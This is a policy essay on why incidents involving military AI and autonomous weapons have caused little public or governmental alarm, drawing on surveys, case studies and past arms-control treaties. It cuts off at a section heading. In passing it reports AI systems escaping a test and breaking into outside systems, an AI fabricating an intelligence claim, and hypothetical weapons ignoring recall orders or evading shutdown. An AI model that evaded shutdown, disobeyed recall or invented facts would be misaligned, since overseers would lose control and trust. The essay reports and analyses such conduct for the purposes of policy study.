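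The researchers who proposed the eight conditions for a warning shot see the same pattern in armed robots. Drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots, and in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only uncrewed machines. The press treated such assaults as defence-industry news. The researchers also think soldiers get used to AI command systems, since operators who start out sceptical reportedly lose their doubts with use.

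Normalisation does not seem to be the main cause. If it were, the first incident should have caused the most alarm, and people should have become more willing to accept the weapons over time. The Libyan case was the first to make headlines around the world, and no government is known to have changed its policy because of it. There is also little sign of growing acceptance. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, carried out in January 2026, almost four years into the full-scale war in Ukraine. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last had the least support in every country. People may have got used to the news without coming to approve of the weapons.

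The public also can't get used to steps it doesn't know about. An Israeli officer said the army was using software of this kind by 2021, but most people first heard of Lavender in April 2024. The public therefore learned all at once about software that officers had had years to get used to. Normalisation explains the limited alarm over drones in Ukraine much better than it explains the limited alarm over targeting systems in Gaza.

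### Do people blame the state instead?

When a weapon kills civilians in a war, there is usually an obvious culprit. Someone who reads that a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia can blame Russia without having any opinion about the drone's software. The legal case against Russia doesn't depend on the software either. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) argues that treating every fuel canister as a target probably amounts to a war crime, and people set that target. The researchers behind the eight conditions expect that if a hostile state used AI in a cyberattack, people would similarly direct their anger at the state and not at the technology.

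A large death toll may even make people less likely to blame software, by making the killing look deliberate. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites research which found that Americans tend to believe high levels of civilian harm were intentional.

People may blame the state because they find it absurd to blame a machine. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some participants read that the pilot was human, and the rest that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

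Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by about 0.6 standard deviations in the United States, 0.8 in Japan and 1.2 in Germany, but their average blame rating for it was still above the middle of the scale. They blamed the general more for sending an AI pilot than for sending a human one, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The average blame for the general and the pilot together did not differ significantly between the versions.

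People are willing to blame a machine, at least when a story presents it as making its own decisions, but news reports seldom describe drones that way. If the experiment's result for total blame holds in the real world, people would assign about as much blame for a war crime by a robot as for the same crime by a person, but divide it differently. There would then be little reason to expect extra outrage just because AI was involved.

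Other experiments give mixed results on who benefits from the division. In three survey experiments, reported in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) found that Americans blamed a drone's operator less for mistakenly killing civilians when the drone was more autonomous. This is compatible with Kneer and Christen's results if the blame moves from the operator to the commander. But *Hiding Behind Machines*, which Kneer and Christen cite, found that superiors could escape punishment more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to a person. That study measured punishment, while Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

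People may turn to regulating a technology when they have nobody to punish for the harm, and in a war they nearly always have somebody to punish. Some evidence for this comes from outside war, in *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which analysed 962 entries in a database of harms involving AI, compiled mainly from news reports. Having an identifiable company to blame did not lead to more accountability. Demand for a response and for legislation was greatest after incidents whose developers and users were unknown, most of which involved deepfakes. The database is not a representative sample, though, and deepfakes may provoke demands for laws for other reasons, such as the fame of some victims.

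The focus on blaming the state rather than the technology helps explain the limited alarm over Gaza and Minab, but not over Libya. The UN panel blamed Turkey for supplying the Kargu-2, but the headlines were about the drone, and the alarm still had very little effect.

### Were the facts too late or too uncertain?

By the time the public learns that AI contributed to an attack, it may have lost interest or accepted another account of what happened. If this delay is the main reason alarm has been limited, incidents where solid evidence of AI's role emerges quickly should cause more alarm.

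In three cases, important information came out late and was unconfirmed or thinly sourced. The Libyan story made headlines about a year after the fighting, with no confirmed death from an autonomous attack. The test near Bakhmut became public after two years, based on one supplier's account. In Minab the deaths were known at once, but the most detailed account of Maven's part did not appear until October and relied on unnamed people. Secrecy also limits alarm about command systems in general, because much of what they do is classified, according to the paper that sets out the eight conditions.

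Slow or poor documentation does not explain the limited alarm over the Zaporizhzhia strike. Seven weeks after it, readers had the victims' names, photographs of the computers from similar drones and a description of the code. That is fast even by civilian standards. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. A few very late reports could have raised that average, but seven weeks is clearly not unusually long. Yet the strike, the best-documented autonomous attack so far, is not known to have changed any government's mind.

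A story can also spread without good evidence. Colonel Hamilton's account of a drone that killed its operator became news even though no such drone existed. Uncertainty probably matters more to governments, since an official who opposes new rules can dismiss an unconfirmed report.

### Are the victims too distant?

Most people in rich countries know nobody in Libya, Gaza or Zaporizhzhia, and they may care less about deaths there than at home. They may care even less about the deaths of enemy soldiers. If so, the level of alarm should depend on who died, and incidents with many civilian victims should cause more alarm.

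Experiments show that people care about foreign civilians when they hear about them. For *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action*, Johns and Davies (2019) ran four survey experiments in the United States and Britain. Respondents read about a Western military action with a higher or lower civilian death toll. In every experiment, support was significantly lower when the toll was higher, though the effect was moderate. This held regardless of who the victims were, according to Peace Science Digest's summary of the study, *More Civilian Casualties, Less Support for Military Action*. Allison and colleagues asked 1,046 American adults to judge hypothetical strikes that varied in expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon, and found that civilian deaths had the largest influence. They also cite earlier work showing that Americans' concern extends even to North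 Korean civilians.

Walsh (2013), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, argues that precise weapons such as drones raise expectations, so people tolerate fewer civilian deaths from them. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for autonomous weapons, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

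These results are evidence against indifference, but distance may still matter. Participants in an experiment are told about the deaths directly, while a real incident competes with other news for attention. Respondents also judged a strike they could imagine supporting, whereas most people who read about Zaporizhzhia had no such choice to make. None of these experiments measured whether the deaths made anyone more worried about AI.

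Competition for attention probably explains the limited alarm better than distance does. Three deaths are easy to miss in a war in which ordinary missiles and drones often kill more people in a night. Soldiers' deaths near Bakhmut were even less noticeable, because artillery was killing soldiers there every day. The attacks in Gaza and Minab killed large numbers of civilians and caused outrage around the world, even in places far away. Distance therefore cannot explain why the outrage was about the wars and did not turn into alarm about AI.

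### Does military success create demand for more AI?

An incident can alarm a government and still lead it to buy more AI. The paper that sets out the eight conditions predicts that this will be the usual response to military AI and gives three examples.

The researchers think a backlash against command systems is unlikely because armies see large benefits and no clear downside. An estimated 80,000 American personnel use Maven, one such system. Image-analysis software made targeting ten times faster, and adding language models reportedly made it another five times faster. The researchers expect that the United States would try harder to stay ahead if a rival caught up.

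Armed robots are attractive because machines are destroyed in place of soldiers. Ukraine's defence ministry counted nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, and its General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%. People who see this may well want their own army to have robots as soon as possible.

The researchers' last example has not happened yet. Advanced AI might write much better software for existing drones, so that one upgraded drone could beat ten others in a dogfight. National security officials would surely notice, but the researchers expect most of them to see an opportunity, and think any backlash might come only from governments that knew they had fallen behind.

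Seeing AI as dangerous doesn't necessarily make people oppose its military use. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more risk in AI, including mass unemployment, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence, to be less supportive of its military use, but found the opposite. They suggest that some people see a dangerous technology as one their country must have. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. These are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show that frightening someone about AI would make them favour military AI.

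How much a weapon's success changes people's minds depends on why they object to it. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of people's opinions depends on their moral convictions and on whether they object to the weapons' nature or to their results. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people thought autonomous weapons were compared with human-operated ones. A weapon that works could win over someone who worries only about errors, but others are harder to persuade. Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016) describes a 2013 survey in which most Americans opposed the weapons, including most of the military personnel, who had the most to gain from them.

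The desire for better weapons explains the behaviour of the United States and Russia well, and the war in Ukraine did push American policy towards more drones. It explains less about the roughly 100 governments that want binding rules. It also doesn't easily explain the limited alarm over the incidents themselves, because neither a drone that hits a wall nor a strike on a school makes AI look appealing.

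### Had everyone expected it?

An event people already expected gives them little reason to change their minds. Campaigners have warned about autonomous weapons for more than a decade, diplomats have discussed them since 2014, and films have shown them for much longer.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI. They also think there is a 95% chance that autonomous drones will kill civilians in some war if control will be lost, and a 90% chance if it won't. When the drones do kill civilians, this person should raise their estimate only to 31%. Suppose instead that a military AI deliberately attacks its own operators, which they had thought 10% likely if control will be lost and 1% likely if it won't. Their estimate should then rise from 30% to 81%.

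An event should change a belief to the extent that it was more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. A freak accident with a one in 1,000 chance either way would astonish everyone, but it should leave the estimate at 30%.

This explanation fits specialists best. Some of them had predicted such weapons for years, and the Libyan report mostly confirmed what they thought. The public may not have expected anything in particular, since Ipsos had to explain autonomous weapons to its respondents before asking about them. Lavender is also a problem for this explanation. It probably surprised most readers, since coverage of military AI had mostly been about killer robots, but it did not lead to restrictions on AI either.

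Testing this would require asking the same people what they expect from military AI before and after an incident. Nobody appears to have done this for any of the cases.

### Did the weapons simply do their job?

People who fear advanced AI mostly fear that it will stop doing what people want. A drone that attacks where its operators sent it is poor evidence of that, however many people it kills. If this is why alarm has been limited, an AI that disobeys without hurting anyone should cause more alarm than one that kills on orders.

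Hamilton's story fits, as do the break-ins by AI agents into outside systems in the summer of 2026. The break-ins became public in July and August, just before the panic that Jacobin describes, though the timing is only weak evidence of a link.

A more recent case is harder to classify. In September 2026 CNN reported that an AI-assisted intelligence report had sent American forces to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, a claim the AI had made up, and the mistake "almost started a war". *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026) quotes a post about the story by one of CNN's reporters, which had more than a million views within four days. The AI was clearly at fault, and nobody died. But the AI had made a mistake rather than disobeyed, and the story's sources are unnamed, so it is uncertain how close the two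 countries came to fighting.

Errors of this kind may not make people fear more capable AI. The Zaporizhzhia drone crashed before reaching the petrol station, and the Patriot computers in 2003 misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles. Both failures suggest that the software was not capable enough, and the natural response is to improve it.

The weapons worked as intended, which could explain why people have not become more worried about AI in general, but it can't explain why governments haven't restricted the weapons. Land mines also work as intended, yet most states have banned anti-personnel mines because of what they do to civilians.

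### What can the cases separate?

Four of the explanations are about the incident itself, so they can be compared across cases:

| Case | Evidence | Who or what people mainly blamed | Victims | Did the system do its job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | No confirmed autonomous attack | The drone | Soldiers, if anyone | Unknown |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Detailed accounts from officers, which Israel disputes | Israel | Thousands of civilians, in strikes with and without AI | Mostly, with errors the army reportedly accepted |
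| Near Bakhmut, about 2024 | One supplier's account, two years later | The drones | Soldiers | Apparently |
| Minab, 2026 | Deaths clear at once, AI's part still disputed | The United States | 157 people, mostly children | It reportedly relied on an outdated record |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Wreckage and code, after seven weeks | Russia and the drone | Three civilians | No, it hit a wall |

Good evidence was not enough to cause lasting alarm in Zaporizhzhia, nor were headlines blaming a machine in Libya or large numbers of civilian victims in Gaza and Minab. But no case had all three. People blamed a state in the cases where many civilians died, and when headlines blamed a machine, either the facts were doubtful or few people died. All three together might cause much more alarm, but none of these cases tests that.

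The other three explanations (normalisation, demand for more AI and expectation) depend on the audience as much as on the incident. The same strike could seem routine to a general, persuade a defence minister to buy more AI and shock a student. Only surveys before and after an incident could test these explanations properly.

Five cases are too few to show which of the seven possible causes limited the alarm, since seven causes that are each either present or absent can combine in 128 ways. All five cases also had much the same outcome, so there is no incident that caused great alarm to compare them with.

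An experiment could better test why alarm has been limited. Researchers could write one news story about a deadly strike and vary four details: whether a pilot or software chose the target, whether three or 150 people died, whether the facts came out at once or a year later, and whether the software followed its instructions. With as many respondents as Jungherr and colleagues had, each of the 16 versions would have more than 500 readers. The researchers would then ask readers how alarmed they were about AI in general, about weapons and about the state responsible. Existing experiments mostly ask about blame or support for an attack rather than alarm.

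### Is it reasonable not to be alarmed?

Perhaps the alarm has been limited because these are ordinary weapons that followed human orders. Sparrow's account of the Zaporizhzhia strike supports this view. Although he has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, he says of this drone that there was "not an enormous amount of choice going on". He was not sure the drone was fully autonomous, since people had chosen both the petrol station and the kind of target. The new features seemed to be that Russia had used such a drone, that it contained a widely available Nvidia chip and that it killed civilians.

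Commanders also remain legally accountable for choosing targets whatever part AI plays, as *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* notes. On this view, the response to a strike on a petrol station or a crowded house should be to hold the people who ordered it to account, whether or not AI was involved.

This explanation is convincing for Zaporizhzhia. That strike gave people who weren't already worried about losing control of AI no good reason to start. The explanation is less convincing for Gaza, where people gave the orders but, if the reports are right, could not have given so many without the software. *Algorithmic Targeting* argues that when a system proposes targets faster than people can review them, it becomes hard for a commander to exercise meaningful responsibility.

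Sparrow expects armies to hand more and more targeting decisions to machines unless people act together to stop it. He says it is hard to worry much about a modern anti-tank mine, which can tell a tank from a tractor, but easier to see something wrong with an AI such as Claude choosing targets. If reports about the war in Iran are right, Claude was already suggesting targets in February 2026, though people had to approve them.

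### Does talk of catastrophe distract from the killing?

Other critics think there is too little alarm about military AI, and partly blame people who warn of a future catastrophe. In its introduction to the interview, Jacobin complains that debates about whether AI will kill everyone overlook the people it is killing now. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) makes the same complaint about AI's harms in general, and adds that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war. Ball (2026) also objects to these warnings in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

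This argument has some merit, since newspapers have limited space and the Zaporizhzhia story appeared just as the wider panic about AI was growing. Jungherr and colleagues' survey shows that people who worry about AI in general do not necessarily worry about its military uses. The suggestion about exaggeration is also plausible, because an officer who believes that AI is brilliant may be less likely to check its list of targets.

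Talk of AI catastrophe may draw attention to autonomous weapons as well as away from them. Jacobin used the panic about AI to introduce its interview with Sparrow, and Rebecca Gordon's essay on lethal drones opened with the AI agents that had escaped from a test. Distraction also can't explain the whole pattern, because the Libyan story came out in 2021, before ChatGPT and long before politicians were warning of an AI apocalypse, and it had no more effect on policy than later stories did. A weekly count of articles about drone deaths in August and September 2026 could show whether coverage fell as the panic grew.

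## What kind of military incident could cause wider alarm?

Weapons that attacked their own side and kept attacking after an order to stop would probably do the most to make people fear AI itself, because there would be no enemy to blame and people would have lost control. This is a judgement, since no such incident is known. The history of other weapons gives some idea of what moves governments. Governments have accepted three major restrictions after public campaigns: on nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, on blinding lasers in 1995 and on anti-personnel mines in 1997. Only the campaign against nuclear tests owed much to a single incident.

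### The Lucky Dragon and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in the Castle Bravo test. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, shows that the planners expected about 6 megatons but got 15, roughly 1,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on nearby islanders and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, which was 14 miles outside the area the US Navy had closed.

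The American government had wanted to keep the test secret, but the news came out when the boat reached port on 14 March. The men had burns and bleeding gums, and their hair was falling out. According to the history magazine Distillations, the story became a national obsession in Japan. At the end of the month Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, alarmed people further by saying at a press conference about the test that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse.

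People in Japan were afraid to eat tuna, so fishmongers had a direct interest in ending the nuclear tests. *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment* (Kulacki, 2020) describes how 500 fishmongers met in a Tokyo market and started a petition. A reading group of housewives in another part of the city helped launch a national appeal, which had 20 million signatures by the end of 1955, when Japan had about 90 million people. By comparison, the online petition after the Zaporizhzhia deaths had about 19,000 signatures in its first days.

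In April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within weeks. They argued that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty took nine years to achieve. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, attribute President Dwight Eisenhower's support in 1957 for a test ban partly to public fear of fallout. The nuclear powers of the time stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. A record 178 tests took place in 1962. The Cuban missile crisis that October then gave both superpowers a reason to ease tensions. They still could not agree on inspections, so in 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which each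 could detect without inspecting the other's territory. The treaty did not ban underground tests.

The Lucky Dragon incident was therefore only one of the treaty's causes. It gave the public a reason to care about fallout, and new tests sustained that concern until a much more frightening crisis made leaders willing to sign.

### Landmines

Mines injured people one at a time, over decades and in dozens of countries, so the campaign against them had no single incident like the Lucky Dragon. Aid groups kept meeting victims in the course of other work, and in October 1992 some of them formally launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. In *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, Williams (1999), the campaign's coordinator, credits its success to evidence from the field, a clear and consistent message, and governments willing to break with normal diplomacy.

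Campaigners against landmines focused their argument on the victims. *Anti-personnel landmines*, an online course text, explains that the campaigners publicised the long-term suffering mines caused and argued that it far outweighed the military benefit, so that governments had to justify keeping the weapons. Survivors also represented the campaign in person. One of them, Tun Channareth of Cambodia, received the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025).

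It helped that many officers thought mines had little military value. The ICRC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a study of wars since 1940, concluded that the mines had little or no effect on the outcome of fighting. Senior commanders from several countries unanimously endorsed this main conclusion at a meeting in Geneva in February 1996.

*An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) describes how quickly the mine ban treaty followed once governments stopped waiting for consensus. In May 1996, states failed to agree on a ban under the CCW, the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged governments to return to Ottawa and sign a ban before the end of 1997. Only about 50 governments publicly supported a full ban at the time, but Austria circulated a draft within weeks. In the final negotiations,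 a two-thirds majority could make decisions, and only states that had already endorsed the goal could vote. The negotiations began just after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, and the press coverage helped. In December 1997, 121 governments signed the treaty.

### Blinding lasers

Governments banned blinding lasers when there had been almost no victims. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, but most states thought such weapons were science fiction. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) recounts how the ICRC then held four meetings of experts, partly to answer the objection that it is better to be blinded than killed. Because the ICRC had few laser victims to show, it published a brochure in 1994 with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

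A product launch ended the indifference. In spring 1995 a Chinese company offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that advertised its ability to injure an enemy's eyes. An American rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away was also about to go into production. In May Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary. The Pentagon had opposed a ban but changed its position on 1 September, three weeks before the conference that adopted one.

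The ban on blinding lasers covers only those specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, which the Pentagon considered vital. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), states expected to object stayed silent.

*Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (Acronym Institute, 1998) reproduces a Red Cross statement calling the blinding laser ban the first since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet deployed on the battlefield. That is nearly right, but *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported on an American soldier who lost his sight in the 1991 Gulf War when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker while looking through a rangefinder. The ICRC considered him one of the first known victims.

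### What helped in all three cases

In each case people could picture the victim, and the link between the weapon and the injury was simple. Campaigners also had a demand they could state in one sentence, and armies could meet it without giving up much. The nuclear powers could still test underground, few officers thought mines decided wars, and lasers remained legal for purposes other than blinding people.

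Past weapons treaties give less support to the common assumptions that a treaty requires a sudden shock and that a shock brings one quickly. A shock helped against nuclear tests, but the bans on landmines and blinding lasers came without one. The test ban treaty came nine years after the Lucky Dragon incident. If a drone disaster in 2027 led to a treaty at the same pace, the treaty would arrive in 2036, which may be far too late to influence how advanced AI develops.

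Autonomous weapons are a harder case. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists four conditions under which arms control is more likely to succeed: a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons, a weapon whose perceived horror outweighs its military value, a way to check that others comply, and a small number of states that need to agree. Autonomous drones do poorly on the first three. The same drone can be autonomous on one flight and not on the next, jamming increases the military value of autonomy every year, and nobody can see a software setting from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), verification is likely to be even harder for military AI than for biological weapons, because software is intangible, changes quickly and often has civilian uses. In 1963 the superpowers got round their dispute over inspections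 by banning only the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for software.

### Six possible incidents

The ratings below are judgements about incidents that might happen in the next five years, based on six of the criteria for a warning shot. "Backlash" includes hostility to AI in weapons as well as to AI in general.

| Incident | Likelihood | Visibility | Suddenness | Surprise | Attribution to AI | Backlash |
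|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared flaw makes many drones attack their own troops | Low | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
| A drone swarm kills civilians in a country at peace | Low | High | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Automated weapons cause a clash between nuclear powers | Low | High | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Police or soldiers use armed robots on a domestic crowd | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
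| Autonomous drones carry out an assassination or terrorist attack | High | High | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| A weapon ignores a recall order | Medium | Low | High | High | High | Medium |

Mass fratricide is unlikely for now because most autonomous drones fly behind enemy lines, where there are few friendly troops. If it happened, the army could hardly blame the enemy, unless it suspected hacking. But the army would control the site and the records, so the public might see very little. The backlash is hard to predict. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 killed three people, and the US Army changed its procedures but kept the weapon. A single incident that killed 300 might end a programme.

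A drone swarm could reach a country at peace if jamming sent it off course or its operators gave it the wrong area to search. Residents would film it, and few would have expected a war their country wasn't fighting to reach their town. However, their government would know which country had launched the drones, and the obvious response would be to demand better air defences.

A clash between nuclear powers would frighten more people than anything else on the list, but its cause might remain unknown if the relevant records were on a boat that sank. Backlash gets a medium rating because the Cuban missile crisis made both superpowers more willing to accept limits. People could draw a lesson about AI from the clash only if it ended quickly.

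Among uses of robots, the researchers behind the eight conditions are most interested in armed robots facing a domestic crowd. They note that no step so far has caused worldwide alarm, and suppose that it would come when people see machines suppress a crowd of their fellow citizens, particularly in the United States or another wealthy democracy. Decades of films might help people see this as crossing a line. The researchers worry that people would direct their anger at the robots, their manufacturers and the police rather than at the companies developing advanced AI, but add that this may not matter if people turn against AI in general.

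That seems right, but the first armed police robots would probably have a person at the controls, because nobody is jamming police radio links. Critics would call them killer robots, and the police would reply, truthfully, that an officer had pulled the trigger. The rating for backlash is high because there would be no foreign enemy, but part of the public might side with the police, especially if the crowd had been violent.

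Autonomous drones are well suited to assassination and terrorism because they need no radio link that could reveal the attacker's location. In 2018, attackers used drones against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The researchers think that killing someone in a place with supposedly good drone defences would impress national security officials. Most other people would be horrified by the killers and ask for more protection, some of which would use AI.

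The last case covers two different events. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive a recall order, and armies accept that risk whenever they launch one. A drone that receives the order and continues its mission is closer to what people fear from advanced AI, even if the cause is an ordinary programming error. A log showing that the order arrived would be unusually clear evidence of this second kind of event. But if the drone hit an empty field, the incident would barely be news, and the army would have every reason to keep it secret.

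No candidate does well on every criterion, and a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. If an incident had an independent 70% chance of meeting each of the last five criteria, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting all five.

An incident that combined friendly fire with a failure to obey orders to stop could cause wider alarm than either failure alone. If a group of drones attacked its own side and continued for ten minutes while officers tried to call it off, the deaths would draw attention, and the failed orders would make it hard to blame anyone except the people who had built and deployed the drones. This combination is less likely than either failure alone, though perhaps not by much, since the same flaw could cause both.

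### An enemy to blame

Suppose a swarm of drones kills 200 people in a Polish town. If Russia launched the swarm, Poles will want more air defences and probably more drones of their own. But if the Polish army launched it during an exercise, they will want the army to ground it, even though the software, the footage and the number of dead could be identical.

The mine ban treaty shows that fear of an enemy can weaken a ban even after the campaign for it has succeeded. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that all five gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason, and that three of them plan to make new mines. These governments had become more afraid of Russia, though mines were as cruel as before. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also loosened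 American limits on mines in December 2025.

A new invasion would be shocking, but it would be a poor warning shot about AI. The researchers who set out the eight conditions suggest that a widely publicised military campaign against civilians might still shock people if it happened somewhere they were not used to seeing one, such as in a Russian incursion into Poland or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. People would surely notice, but they would be thinking about Russia or China rather than AI.

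Alarm can also create demand for weapons even when there is no enemy to arm against, if someone can sell a remedy. After a friendly-fire incident, a manufacturer could offer software that is better at recognising friendly troops. After an assassination, it could offer drones that hunt other drones. These purchases might be sensible, but they would increase the use of military AI.

The organisation that would do the buying is growing. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring American drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If an incident happens in 2027, this command may have a plan ready before the diplomats in Geneva finish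 their text.

### Do any forecasts exist?

Nobody appears to have published forecasts of how likely these six incidents are or how people would react to them. The closest evidence is about AI disasters in general. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about the danger from AI and asked what would change their estimates of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe.

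The sceptics' initial estimate was about 0.1%. They expected to raise it to only 0.25% after an escalating series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, but to 1% if an evaluation group found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

The sceptics treated the disasters as roughly two and a half times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not, and the finding about shutdown as about ten times as likely. This supports the idea that people learn more about advanced AI from a loss of control than from a large number of deaths. The comparison is imperfect, because $10 billion of damage would count as one of the disasters even if nobody died.

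The numbers measure belief in one extreme outcome, and a person whose estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.25% could still demand strict rules after 100,000 deaths. Participants were also predicting how their own beliefs would change, which people often get wrong.

Some people in the AI safety debate argue that an AI caught copying itself would convince technical experts, but that national security officials might see it as an odd fault that the company had fixed. They expect officials to take more notice of a sudden jump in an army's abilities, or of an AI that designs new weapons of mass destruction. One suggestion is that intelligence agencies list the warning signs in advance, so that they can later tell the president that, for example, two of them have occurred. Such a report would be much less dramatic than a disaster, but it would reach someone who can act.

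### Which responses are ready?

The quickest response is to suspend the weapon, which a defence minister can do in a day. This is clearly the right response to a shared flaw, because every other copy may have it. Suspension is much harder during a war in which troops depend on the weapon. It also ends once engineers say they have found the fault, even if they don't understand why the software behaved as it did.

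The main US rules are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose latest publicly known version was issued in January 2023. It requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended to stop or seek an operator's input. A weapon that failed to respond to a recall would probably break these existing rules, so the response might be to enforce them.

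The directive may soon change. The president ordered an update in June 2026, and Just Security described it as still pending in July. The deadline passed in early September, and no new text appears to be public. The president's memorandum also requires a review every year, according to CSIS. After an incident, that review would give anyone who wants tighter or looser rules a fixed occasion to press for them.

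Congress has taken an interest too. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their own judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee had just put the requirement for human judgement into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the requirement became law, Hegseth could not remove it by rewriting a directive. The bill would therefore give Congress a useful way to respond if an incident happened while it was still under debate.

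No international agreement covers encounters between autonomous craft, but Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed one in 2021. Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would be modelled on the 1972 deal that set rules for US and Soviet ships and aircraft meeting at sea. It would cover how uncrewed boats and aircraft behave near each other, and would make it clearer whether a person had intended what a machine did. Such rules may be easier to enforce on machines than on sailors, because a navy can program them into every boat at once. Two navies could agree, for example, that no uncrewed boat will return fire at another vessel without a person's approval. Neither could easily check the other's software, but each would have a reason to comply, because neither wants its boats to start a war by accident.

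Human control of nuclear launch is the most developed of these ideas. Several nuclear-armed states have promised it in some form, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If AI caused or amplified a false alarm, the obvious next step would be for states to turn these promises into a binding agreement. That agreement would still be hard to verify, and it would not cover software that only advises a leader.

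Investigation is the least controversial response and may be the most useful. The investigators would need access to the weapon's logs and the power to publish their findings, and they should not work for the unit that launched the weapon. In several cases so far, the public never learned for certain what the software had done. An honest report could settle that question within months.

If Anyone Builds It credits detailed investigation of every plane crash with keeping fatal accidents below one in 20 million flight hours. It doubts that this method would work for advanced AI, because engineers do not understand the inside of a trained model as they understand an aircraft. When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. The same problem applies, to a lesser extent, to a drone that has learned to recognise targets from pictures.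 Investigators could establish what it attacked and which orders it had received, but they might not be able to establish why it mistook a friendly vehicle for an enemy one.

### Would any of this reach advanced AI?

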